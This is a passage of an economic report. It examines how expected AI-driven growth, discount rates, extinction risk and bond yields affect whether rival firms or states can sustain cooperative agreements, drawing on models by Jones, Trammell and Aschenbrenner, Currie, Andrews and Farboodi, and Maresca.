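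Cheating becomes even more attractive if firms can see a downturn coming. If demand swings 50% above and below its average, the critical discount factor for two firms is 0.6 when the swings are random and 0.63 when good and bad years alternate. It is higher when they alternate because the punishment for cheating in a good year starts in a bad year, when there is less profit to lose. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, find that the gain from cheating is largest in booms, but that collusion is hardest to sustain in recessions, when firms would lose relatively little profit in a price war. At the same level of demand, prices are therefore lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

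Bagwell and Staiger (1997), in *Collusion over the Business Cycle*, connect the two cases. Their market switches at random between fast and slow growth. The highest price the firms can sustain may be higher in booms if fast growth tends to continue, and lower in booms if slow growth tends to follow. Prices swing more when firms expect booms to be short.

The same past growth can leave firms able to tolerate very different lags, depending on what profits do next. Suppose two firms have a cost of capital of 12% and their market has just taken off. If profits stay level from now on, they can tolerate a lag of 5.8 years. If profits grow at 50% a year for three more years and then level off, the limit rises to 7.2 years. If profits hold for one year and then fall to a tenth, it drops to just under eleven months.

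### Which case fits an AI boom?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its quarterly revenue in the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. The latest figures come from Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and the first-quarter figure comes from Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). The figure for late 2025 is the annual total in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) minus the earlier quarters.

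| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1.4 | |
| October–December 2025 | about 2.0 | about 45% |
| January–March 2026 | 4.7 | about 130% |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 47% |

Even in the latest, slower quarter, growth was equivalent to a continuous rate of about 150% a year, compared with the 2.5% that most forecasters expect for the American economy. If the stakes for AI firms grew at close to this rate, their γ would be far above any plausible cost of capital. The slowdown also only returned growth to its pace of late 2025. Five quarters are a short record, but they fit a fast trend with a temporary surge in the first half of 2026 better than a boom that has already ended.

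These numbers are more reliable than most revenue claims by private AI companies, because American law makes a company liable for material misstatements in a prospectus. But they come from the company itself, and interim results are normally unaudited. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy. Run-rate revenue is a different measure that scales up recent sales to a full year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives about $71 billion for the end of September, slightly more than four times the third quarter's revenue.

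Revenue is also a poor measure of the stakes, which depend on profits. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, so its adjusted profit rose only 16%, from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. Without the adjustments, the company went from an operating profit to a loss, which it attributes mainly to expensive short-term computing capacity. A company's revenue can also grow because it takes customers from rivals, which doesn't increase what the industry as a whole could gain by cooperating.

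According to Morningstar figures cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by a fifth in September. Price cuts among the leading firms lower their current profits, but they do not reduce what those firms could earn by keeping prices high together, and may increase it if cheaper models attract more customers. Competition from outside the group can reduce those potential earnings, because it limits the price the leading firms could charge even if they cooperated. Freely downloadable models trail the leading ones by about four months, according to the research institute Epoch AI. On the developer platform Vercel, their share of text traffic rose from 13% in April to more than half in August, although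 Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there.

With computing capacity in short supply, a firm that is already selling all it can produce gains little by undercutting its rivals, but they also have less power to punish it. Fabra's *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* shows that when capacity is tight enough, firms earn more even during a price war if demand is rising. Cheating can then cost less in a growing market than in a shrinking one, which reverses Haltiwanger and Harrington's result.

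Anthropic's spending commitments give a rough idea of what the firms expect. The company has promised roughly $900 billion, mostly for computing, and Understanding AI estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup it. Revenue would have to grow about 35% a year to rise from the third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year to $300 billion by the end of 2030. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns that growth could decline and fluctuate (Arizona Daily Star, *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, 2026).

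Suppose that profits grew at the same 35% and the cost of capital were 12%. Each later year's profits would then be worth more than the last, even after discounting, and a firm would have good reason to protect a cooperative arrangement unless the termination hazard exceeded 23% a year. The hazard could easily be that high in this industry. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and none of the leading companies has kept the best model for long.

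## What if the cost of a breakdown does not shrink as people get richer?

Extra income matters less to people as they get richer. So far in this report, this has made cooperation harder, because it shrinks the future gains that give rivals a reason to keep an agreement. But it also shrinks the reward for cheating. If a breakdown would bring a war that left everyone destitute, growth reduces that reward without reducing the loss from war, so the agreement becomes easier to keep.

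### Losses that end at a fixed level

If θ = 2, utility is −1/c plus a constant. Cheating that raises a player's consumption by 20% then adds 0.167 to utility at a consumption of 1, but only 0.0017 at a consumption of 100. If a breakdown would reduce consumption to 0.5 however rich the player was before, the player would lose 1 unit of utility from a consumption of 1 and 1.99 units from a consumption of 100. The loss is six times the gain for the poorer player and about 1,200 times the gain for the richer one.

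If cheating leads either to the gain G or to the loss L, it pays only when the chance of the loss is below G/(G + L). This gives the highest chance of collapse that a player would accept:

| θ | Consumption 1 | Consumption 10 | Consumption 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 11% | 9% |
| 1 | 21% | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 14% | 0.9% | 0.08% |

Wealth makes players more careful at every θ, but the effect is much smaller when θ is low. At θ = 0.5, the acceptable chance never falls below 8.7%.

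All of this depends on a breakdown leaving the player at a fixed level of consumption, however rich it was before. If a breakdown instead took away half of the player's consumption, the first column would apply at every level of wealth. A firm that loses part of a growing market is in that position, so growth does not make it more careful. War on home soil, the collapse of a state and extinction come closer to leaving the player at a fixed level.

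The Ramsey rule gives the wrong discount rate for such losses, because it values one extra unit of goods and not the loss of nearly everything. Suppose a player starts at a consumption of 1, with θ = 2, and might spend one year at 0.5, t years from now. Seen from today, that year costs

e^(−ρt)·(2 − e^(−gt)).

With ρ = 1% and 30% growth, a destitute year ten years away weighs 1.76 times as much as one now, because the player will be richer by then and have more to lose. A small, fixed amount of goods ten years away weighs only 0.002 times as much as the same amount now. Once consumption is high, the loss from becoming destitute levels off, and the discount rate on a destitute year settles at ρ.

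The longest tolerable lag also changes, because the gain and the loss now fade at different rates. Let G and L be the yearly gain from undetected cheating and the yearly loss after detection, and let k_G and k_L be the rates at which they lose weight. Cooperation holds if

G(1 − e^(−k_GΔ))/k_G ≤ L·e^(−k_LΔ)/k_L.

Suppose that G and L are equal at the start, so δ* is 0.5. Suppose also that the gain is a fixed percentage of consumption, the loss is constant in utility, θ is 2, ρ is 1% and the termination hazard is 4%. Then k_L is 5% at any growth rate, while k_G is 7% at 2% growth and 35% at 30% growth. The tolerable lag rises from 15 years at 2% growth to 39 years at 30%. If the stakes were fixed in goods, with the other numbers unchanged, it would fall from 7.7 years to 1.1.

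An expected boom doesn't cause such an agreement to unravel in advance either. Cheating becomes less attractive every year, so if the agreement holds at the start, both sides can expect it to hold later.

A breakdown deters a breach only if the breach would lead to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat to defect forever is believable because the punisher loses nothing by carrying it out. A threat to start a ruinous war becomes less believable as the side making it gets richer, because that side also has more to lose. The argument therefore works best where a breach creates the danger by itself, for example when an arms race makes an accidental war more likely.

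### Safety as a good that does not grow

Many agreements offer small improvements in safety, such as an inspection scheme that slightly lowers the yearly chance of an accident. Growth gives people more cars and software, but it doesn't automatically make them safer. Safety then becomes scarcer relative to other goods, so people will give up more of those goods for the same reduction in risk.

Hoel and Sterner (2006), in *Discounting and Relative Prices*, worked out what this kind of scarcity does to discounting. Their subject was environmental quality, but the mathematics fits any good that grows more slowly than the economy. Let C be ordinary consumption and E the amount of safety, and let utility be

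U = [(1 − a)C^(1−1/σ) + aE^(1−1/σ)]^(σ(1−θ)/(σ−1)) / (1 − θ),

where a sets the importance of safety. The new parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution: if safety could be bought and its relative price rose by 1%, people would buy σ% less of it relative to other goods. A low σ means that other goods are a poor replacement for safety.

The value of a unit of safety, measured in goods, is the ratio of the two marginal utilities:

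U_E/U_C = (a/(1 − a))·(C/E)^(1/σ).

If E is constant and C grows at g, this price rises at the rate g/σ. While safety makes up a small part of total welfare, the value of a unit of goods falls at about ρ + θg, as in the Ramsey rule. A unit of safety is worth its price times the value of goods, so its discount rate is the difference between the two:

ρ + θg − g/σ = ρ + (θ − 1/σ)g.

With θ = 1.5 and ρ = 1%, the discount rate on safety is initially about:

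| σ | g = 2% | g = 10% | g = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 4% | 16% | 46% |
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 16% |
| 0.67 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0% | −4% | −14% |

The top row is the ordinary Ramsey rule. At σ = 1, the result is the same as for stakes that grow as fast as consumption, because the price of safety rises as fast as incomes. Below σ = 0.67, the growth term is negative, so faster growth makes future safety worth more today.

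A rate of −14% cannot last. As safety becomes scarcer, it accounts for a growing share s of total welfare, and the full formula is

ρ + (1 − s)(θ − 1/σ)g.

If safety starts at 5% of welfare, σ is 0.5 and growth is 30%, the discount rate starts at −13%. It rises to −6% after ten years, when safety accounts for about half of welfare, and is slightly positive after twenty. Because the rate is negative throughout the first ten years, people would value a unit of safety ten years from now about 2.9 times as much as one today.

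In Hoel and Sterner's example, growth is 2.5% and the environment starts with a 10% share, with θ = 1.5 and σ = 0.5. The discount rate for environmental goods starts at −0.1% and rises towards 1%, while the Ramsey rule gives 4.75%. *An Even Sterner Review* later argued that rising relative prices could support the Stern Review's conclusions on climate change without that review's low discount rate.

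The argument's main weakness is uncertainty about σ. Hoel and Sterner found it hard to say which values are reasonable, but leaned towards 0.5 to 1 for the environment. At θ = 1.5, the growth term can be positive or negative within that range, and the range may not apply to protection against war or AI accidents. Money can also buy some kinds of safety, such as better warning systems, in which case E would grow too.

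### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

For extinction, the model needs one more number, the value of being alive at all. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones sets the utility of death to zero and adds a constant ū to the utility of consumption, so that life is better than death. For θ above 1, utility is

u(c) = ū − c^(1−θ)/(θ − 1).

The second term shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility can never exceed ū. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, roughly the figure for the United States today. At θ = 2 and with current consumption set to 1, ū is 7, so infinite consumption would raise a person's utility from 6 to 7.

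Jones then asks how long a society should use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. It should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. With log utility (θ = 1), the society uses the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At θ = 2, it stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead, the society should never use the AI at either value of θ. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

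A second version of the model has a single risk at the moment of adoption. Without AI, growth is 2% and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest extinction risk that a planner should accept:

| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

At θ = 2, going from fast growth to infinite consumption hardly changes the acceptable risk, because utility is already close to its ceiling. Longer life raises the acceptable risk about sixfold. Wealth does not make an extra year of life less valuable, so even very rich people would still be tempted by an AI expected to halve death rates.

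Putting more weight on the future makes this exception stronger. With infinite consumption and θ = 2, Jones finds that lowering the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI does not lengthen life, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does. Patience could therefore help or hinder an agreement to develop AI slowly, depending on whether the parties expect AI to lengthen their lives.

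Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse than that, and counting it as worse would lower all these figures.

### Does expected growth buy more safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a planner who can give up some consumption each year to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. As people get richer, giving up a given amount of consumption reduces their utility less, and survival becomes more valuable because life is better. The planner therefore spends more on safety, and the yearly risk can rise at first and later fall.

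In their model, a planner who learns that growth will speed up later also spends more on safety right away. A sacrifice today reduces utility by as much as before, but the future it protects is worth more. By contrast, a fixed stake in goods loses value as soon as people expect to be rich.

The size of this effect depends on θ. With Jones's numbers and θ = 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% makes the future worth only 7% more, because life cannot get much better. With log utility, it makes the future worth three times as much. People with θ = 2 would therefore respond little to news of a boom, and would become much more careful only after it had made them rich.

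In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which may easily be high. This assumes a planner who adjusts safety policy as technology advances. Their slides include a case where policy improves on a fixed timetable instead, and there faster progress turns a limited total risk into certain catastrophe. They also find that faster growth has an ambiguous effect on risk when the danger comes from the act of developing a technology, as it might with the first powerful AI.

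Rivals, unlike a single planner, have to coordinate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes an earlier model in which people also shift towards safety as they recognise the danger, and notes that a lack of coordination, for example, could prevent this. It adds that people may take no precautions if a powerful AI's values are locked in before anyone realises that rising consumption increases the risk. Even without such a lock-in, greater wealth may make each side want safety more without giving them a way to trust each other.

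*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, applies Jones's trade-off to a race between two teams. Each unit of AI use raises everyone's consumption by about 10% and adds a 1% risk of extinction. The team that gets furthest wins, and the loser ends up with, for example, 30% less consumption than the winner. One team starts ahead and pushes on until the other would rather lose than take the extra risk of overtaking. That point always comes, because the prize matters less as the teams get richer, while the risk of overtaking stays the same.

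The race can stop very late, though. With log utility and a lead worth 1.8 units of AI use, Currie finds that consumption grows a million-fold before the race stops, and humanity has about a 25% chance of survival. A planner would stop after 55-fold growth, with a 67% chance of survival. The thesis's formula for other values of θ implies that at θ = 2 the race stops after 3.6-fold growth, with an 88% chance of survival.

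These figures understate how long the race lasts, because Currie's condition leaves out the extra growth the second team would gain by using more AI than the leader. Including that growth, the race at θ = 2 stops after consumption has grown 4.9-fold, and the probability of survival falls to 85%. With log utility (θ = 1), consumption has to grow about 24 billion-fold before the race stops, and the probability of survival falls to 9%. In theory, rising wealth stops the race in both cases, but it does so early enough to matter only if θ is well above 1.

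The second team also races harder if it starts out poorer, since extra consumption is worth more to it. Currie doubts that the wealth effect would matter much in practice, and finds it hard to imagine the United States persuading China not to race by arguing that there will be enough GDP for everyone. Currie expects rising danger to be the main deterrent. The thesis's simple model is a one-off contest without discounting, so it shows how wealth changes the value of the prize but cannot test whether a repeated agreement would hold.

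### Why wealth may not bring caution

The strong results above need a θ well above 1, which gives utility a ceiling. If θ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and in Jones's model any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. But estimates of θ come from people whose consumption differs by modest multiples, so they are weak evidence about whether utility would be close to a ceiling at a hundred times today's consumption.

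New products could remove the ceiling on utility even if people tire quickly of each one. Suppose there are N products, each yields a bounded utility f, and people spread their total consumption c evenly across them. Total utility is then N·f(c/N). If consumption and the number of products both grow 100-fold, total utility also grows 100-fold, and an extra unit of goods is worth as much as before. Growth then no longer shrinks the temptation to cheat or the value of future gains that are fixed in goods, so the argument that growth weakens cooperation is also weaker.

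A player may also expect to escape the loss. A government may believe that it would win the war, and shareholders in an AI company can lose only the money they invested if its product ruins other people. At θ = 2, growth from a consumption of 1 to 100 makes the feared loss about 200 times larger relative to the gain. A player who was at first certain of suffering the loss would have to put the chance at one in 200 to be as tempted as before. Someone facing extinction would need a lot of confidence to believe that, but shareholders would not, because the losses would fall on other people.

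The risk of extinction can itself reduce patience. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare it with the risk of one person's death. People who care about their descendants discount less for their own deaths because their children live on, but nothing offsets extinction. The extinction risk therefore adds fully to the discount rate, which weakens the incentive to reduce it. With ρ = 1%, cutting the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth almost ten times as much when the risk is 1% as when it is 5%. When the loss is discounted at only about ρ, adding one percentage point of risk can cut the tolerable lag by more than half.

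Finally, a loss that does not shrink as players get richer makes it more dangerous to be cheated. If a rival's secret breach could lead to conquest, the payoff S from cooperating while the other defects falls far below P, the payoff when both defect. In the earlier example of two players unsure of each other's intentions, with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0 and a discount factor of 0.96, a player needed only 4% confidence that the other would cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile. If being cheated meant losing 10 points in the first round instead of 1, the player would need 30% confidence, and at 100 points, 81%. Two rich rivals might therefore both defect even when they have almost nothing to gain by cheating, because being the only one to keep the agreement would be so damaging.

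## Have expectations of AI-driven growth raised interest rates?

Bond prices show how much weight investors give to the future. An inflation-linked government bond pays a fixed amount of goods on a known date. At a real interest rate of 1.6%, a promise of 100 units of goods in thirty years costs 62 units today. An investor who followed the Ramsey rule and was certain of 30% annual growth from now on would pay about a ten-thousandth of one unit for the same promise. So if investors expected the kind of boom that weakens cooperation, long-term yields should be very high.

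### Why a boom should show up in bond yields

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using long-term real interest rates to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. People who expect to be much richer save less and borrow more, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save. Interest rates would rise in both cases, so low long-term rates suggest that investors expect neither outcome soon. American ten-year and thirty-year real rates were both 1.6% at the end of 2022. In the data Chow and colleagues discuss, real rates never exceeded 5%.

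A high yield would not show which of the two outcomes investors expected, although the two affect cooperation differently.

The link between growth and interest rates holds in models where households cannot insure against losing their income, and in those where each generation saves for its own old age. Chow and colleagues note that it would fail if people cared only about how their consumption compares with that of others. As discussed earlier, it could also fail if new products kept extra consumption valuable or if people feared AI would make them poorer.

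Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits but also the rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. Investors in listed shares would also gain little if governments seized the profits, or if the successful company was not listed on a stock market.

Even bond yields reveal only large changes in belief. A bond is a fixed future payoff, so a boom with probability p can remove at most a fraction p of its value. The yield on a bond due in T years can therefore rise by at most

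ln(1/(1 − p))/T.

A 20% chance of a boom raises the ten-year yield by at most 2.2 percentage points and the thirty-year yield by at most 0.7. Low yields are good evidence that investors do not think a boom is nearly certain, but investors could still think it has a one-in-ten chance.

### How closely do rates follow growth?

The size of the predicted rise depends on θ, which Chow and colleagues estimate from past changes in growth forecasts. Some earlier studies found little or no link between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues object that such studies usually estimate expected inflation from past inflation, which can miss sudden changes. They instead measure real rates with inflation-linked bonds where these exist. For a larger sample, they subtract professional inflation forecasts from ordinary yields. After adjusting for default risk, they compare changes in each country's ten-year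 real rate with changes in its ten-year growth forecast.

In twelve such regressions, a rise of one percentage point in expected growth was associated with a rise of 0.2 to 1 points in the real rate, and 0.53 on average. But growth forecasts explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates, so most of those changes had other causes.

Under the Ramsey rule the slope equals θ, and 0.53 is far below the 1 to 1.5 that surveys and other methods suggest. If θ were 0.53, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 percentage points, roughly half as much as log utility implies. With θ that low, growth would also make rivals more patient if the stakes of cooperation grew with the economy.

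The true figure is probably higher, because survey forecasts are an imperfect measure of what investors expect, and such error pulls an estimated slope towards zero. Over five-year changes, where short-term noise matters less, the four slopes average about 0.7. Chow and colleagues also dropped cases in which a country's growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys. The slopes keep the same signs when these cases are included, but the main estimates come from small changes in growth, and the change in a boom would be more than fifty times larger than any of them. In the 2023 version, a planned test using patent announcements was unfinished. That test could have shown that growth expectations cause the change in rates.

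### Bond yields fell when AI companies released new models

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term yields fell when strong new AI models came out. If investors thought that better AI meant faster growth, yields should have risen.

One study found that long-term US Treasury yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around major releases by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. It compared yields fifteen trading days before and after each of fifteen release dates. To check whether chance could explain the fall, the study repeated the comparison with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same two years. Only 2–3% of those sets produced an average change as large at maturities of ten years or more.

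The movements around model releases were of ordinary size but mostly downwards, which surprised Andrews and Farboodi. They had expected unusually large movements in both directions, depending on whether each model was better or worse than investors had hoped. With a shorter window of five days on each side, the fall was not statistically significant.

They first interpreted the result using a model in which one representative investor sets all prices. In that model, yields fall when investors expect slower growth or think extreme outcomes are less likely. The extreme outcomes are extinction and an abundance so great that bonds no longer matter, which both affect bond prices in the same way. If slower expected growth explained the whole fall in yields, the average release would have cut expected yearly growth by 0.13 percentage points at θ = 1 and by 0.07 at θ = 2. If extreme outcomes explained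 it instead, the average release would have cut their yearly chance by 0.13 percentage points.

The second reading is hard to believe once the effects of the releases are added together. Fifteen releases would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by two percentage points. But the 2022 forecasts that Chow and colleagues used put the yearly chance of transformative AI at only 2%, and forecasters were moving their dates earlier during the same period. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) makes a similar calculation for yields. The estimates imply that without the releases, long-term Treasury yields would have been 1.5 percentage points higher than their actual average of about 4.25%.

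The timing raises doubts too. The fifteen windows each span a month and a half around a release, so they overlap, and together they cover about two-thirds of trading days in 2023 and 2024. Three of the releases came in November and early December 2023, when yields were falling fast because investors expected the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. The 2025 draft also gives the same sixteen p-values for corporate bonds and for inflation-linked Treasuries, so one set must be a copying error.

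Andrews and Farboodi have since answered some of these concerns. The July 2026 version, now called *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields still fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The pattern does not depend on any one, two or three releases, and it remains when they control for economic surprises and other news. But the estimated size of the effect has varied between versions. In the model, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.13 percentage points per release in the first version, 0.21 in the September 2025 draft and 0.10 in the latest.

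The new version also separates good news about AI from bad. Andrews and Farboodi count a release as good news if, around the time of the release, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the arrival of general artificial intelligence moved to an earlier date. Yields fell mainly around these releases, and the fall was statistically significant only for them. Disappointment with the new models is therefore unlikely to explain the fall. Either investors think that faster AI progress is bad for consumption, or something other than pessimism about growth moves yields.

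Expected growth from AI may lower Treasury yields by making it less risky to lend to the US government. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that growth makes Treasury bonds safer because it raises tax revenue much faster than spending. According to the official US budget estimates they use, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue would be $572 billion lower and mandatory spending only $43 billion lower. They calculate that 0.1 points of extra growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and, if markets fully priced this in, lower yields by about 0.7 points (1.01 points elsewhere in the article). In their calculation, growth still raises the true risk-free rate, so future goods count for less even as Treasury yields fall.

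If Treasuries had become safer and corporate bonds had not, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened. Andrews and Farboodi found no significant change in that gap. The fiscal explanation therefore works only if corporate bonds became safer by almost the same amount.

### Two models in which unequal wealth changes the answer

Another possibility is that AI enriches some people at the expense of others. MIT Sloan quotes a co-author of the study suggesting that the gains may go mostly to entrepreneurs invested in AI and leave the average person worse off, though she had no specific evidence for this. The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models of how a transfer of income from workers to owners would affect interest rates. One predicts higher rates and the other predicts lower rates.

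*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will one day replace all human labour and raise productivity growth to 30% a year. What used to be paid in wages will then go to whoever controls the AI, and a household that is 10% richer on the day AI arrives will control 10% more of it. Every household therefore saves as much as it can to get ahead of the others, but since all start out equal and save the same amount, none succeeds. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would gain from agreeing to save less.

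Saving normally pushes interest rates down, but in this model only capital gives a household a claim on future AI. Bonds do not, so they have to pay more to attract buyers:

bond rate − return on capital ≈ pωW/(kᵢm).

Here p is the chance that AI arrives next year, ω measures how strongly control of AI depends on wealth, and W is the utility value of all the wages that AI will take over. The household's capital is kᵢ, and m is the expected value of an extra unit of consumption next year. If AI cannot arrive next year, or if everyone gets an equal share of it, the gap disappears.

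In the second model, AI speeds up growth and interest rates fall. The model has households that differ from one another and an AI that automates most human labour, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. Andrews and Farboodi explain that rates fall because good news about AI shifts wealth to households that own risky assets, while the households whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less.

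The Ramsey rule shows how interest rates could fall even as average growth rises sharply. Take ρ = 1% and θ = 1.5, and suppose that owners expect their consumption to grow by 20% a year while workers expect theirs to shrink by 2%. Owners would discount future goods at 31% a year and workers at −2%, so workers would accept a small loss to move goods into the future. Owners would like to borrow from them, but if owners' gains are uncertain or lenders limit how much they can borrow, workers' demand for safe assets sets the yield.

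| | Maresca's 2025 model | Maresca's 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth after AI arrives | 30% (productivity) | 11%, up from 2% |
| Safe interest rate | 10–16% for one year, against about 3% without the race for wealth | near zero |
| Why it moves | households squeeze consumption to own more capital | the people who buy bonds expect to be poorer |
| Other result | saving near 80% of income at the start | extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20% |

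The range in the 2025 model depends on when people expect AI to arrive. Forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra give a one-year interest rate of 9.85%, and the earlier dates on Metaculus give 16.34%. Thirty-year rates are about 12% with either forecast. Without the race for wealth, growth expectations would put them at 7.2% and 5.7%, respectively.

For rivals in the first model, future goods count for less because households have cut their spending so much that an extra unit is worth far more to them now than later. If a rate of 12% applied throughout and the stakes were fixed in goods, the longest tolerable lag at a δ* of 0.5 would be about six years, compared with ten to thirteen years based on growth expectations alone.

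In the second model, a rival's patience depends on what kind of rival it is. A government whose voters live mainly on wages would hardly discount future goods, so it could wait a very long time for the gains from an agreement. A company's shareholders would want a return of over 20% a year on assets as risky as the stock market. Two such companies could tolerate a lag of 3.8 years if the profits at stake stayed level, and a longer lag if those profits grew.

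Both models produce some unrealistic results. Maresca concedes that the 80% saving rate is extreme and that real households would respond less. The first model also treats all households as identical, so it leaves out poor workers whose fear for their wages could push interest rates down.

### What has happened to rates since 2025?

The neutral rate is the real short-term interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated it at 1.36% in early 2025 and 1.65% in mid-2026. This rise of 0.29 percentage points is small for a quantity that nobody can observe directly, and at least three things could have caused it.

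*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the large asset manager PIMCO, reports that a growing share of central bankers argue that AI will push the neutral rate up, because households that expect higher incomes have less reason to save. Some observers point to the late 1990s, when productivity and estimates of the neutral rate rose together. PIMCO sees little support for this argument in the existing evidence.

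The second is the money needed to build data centres and chips. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), optimism about AI raises investment, and the real rate rises because the owners of capital have to postpone consumption to pay for it. Once the capital is in place, the rate ends up lower and wages higher. According to the newsletter Blockworks, Kevin Warsh, Donald Trump's choice to chair the Federal Reserve, expects a similar sequence for prices, with AI spending raising measured prices over the next year and AI lowering them in the long run.

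The third is government borrowing. Kung and Paron use official US projections in which federal debt rises from 100% of GDP today to 172% by 2055. Investors may want a higher return to hold that much more debt.

A small increase in expected growth would be enough to explain the entire rise in interest rates. The increase would be 0.2 percentage points at θ = 1.5, or about 0.5 points with Chow and colleagues' slope of 0.53. Both are tiny compared with the 28-point gap between ordinary and explosive growth.

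The cause of a rate rise also affects how much it matters for cooperation. If government debt pushes the rate up, the effective discount rate k rises by the full amount, because the stakes don't grow any faster. If expected growth pushes it up, the stakes may also grow faster, which can offset the rise. So a company or state that cooperates over a share of a growing economy has more reason to worry about rate rises caused by debt than about those caused by expected growth.

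### From yields to patience

Even if the whole rise in the neutral rate goes into k, the discount factor changes very little. If k rises from 4% to 4.4%, a larger increase than the neutral rate's, the yearly discount factor falls by about 0.004, and the longest tolerable lag at a δ* of 0.5 falls from 17.3 years to 15.8. With a one-year lag, the largest cartel that could sustain a high price would shrink from 25 firms to 23.

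The lag formula also gives the interest rate at which a given agreement would fail. With stakes fixed in goods, no termination hazard and a yearly interest rate i, cooperation holds if

i ≤ (1/δ*)^(1/Δ) − 1.

The table shows the highest real rate at which firms that share a market equally could keep prices high:

| Detection lag | Two firms | Five firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 25% | 11% |
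| 2 years | 41% | 12% | 5.4% |
| 5 years | 15% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| 10 years | 7.2% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

The two-firm column also applies to any pair of rivals with a δ* of 0.5, including two states. A rise in the safe rate from 1.36% to 1.65% does not cross any threshold in the table. The rise would matter for an agreement between ten parties that took seven years to detect a breach, because the limit on the discount rate there is 1.5%. Two parties discounting at the safe rate could tolerate a detection lag of 51 years before the rise and 42 years after it, and it is hard to think of a breach that would stay hidden that long. Companies discount at more than the safe rate, which puts them closer to the limits, but an extra 0.3 percentage points still makes little difference.

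Real yields would have to reach about 15%, three times the highest level in Chow and colleagues' data, for growth expectations to threaten an agreement between two rivals with a five-year lag. A ten-year yield that high would mean investors thought explosive growth was about 70% likely to start right away. For five firms with a two-year lag, the yield would have to be 12%.

Rising interest rates are a greater threat to agreements that have many members and are slow to detect cheating. An agreement among ten firms that take two years to detect cheating would fail at a real interest rate of 5.4%, close to the highest on record. About a one-in-three chance of a boom would be enough to raise the ten-year real yield from 1.65% to that level.

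Bond yields reflect the views of all investors, and the people who run AI companies may be much more confident of a boom. Suppose that a company's owners gave a 50% chance to explosive growth starting now, while the rest of the market gave it almost none. The owners would value a fixed amount of goods due in ten years about half as much as the market does. If they borrowed enough at today's low rates, their discount rate would move towards the market's. If lenders or shareholders prevented that borrowing, the company could be much less patient than government bond yields suggest.

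## Do firms cooperate less when discount rates rise?

If the head of an AI company is sure that a boom is coming but bond investors are not, the company's patience depends on whose forecast sets its discount rate. According to economic theory, the market's forecast sets the rate for a firm with easy access to credit, whatever the firm's head believes.

### Why an impatient owner may still keep an agreement

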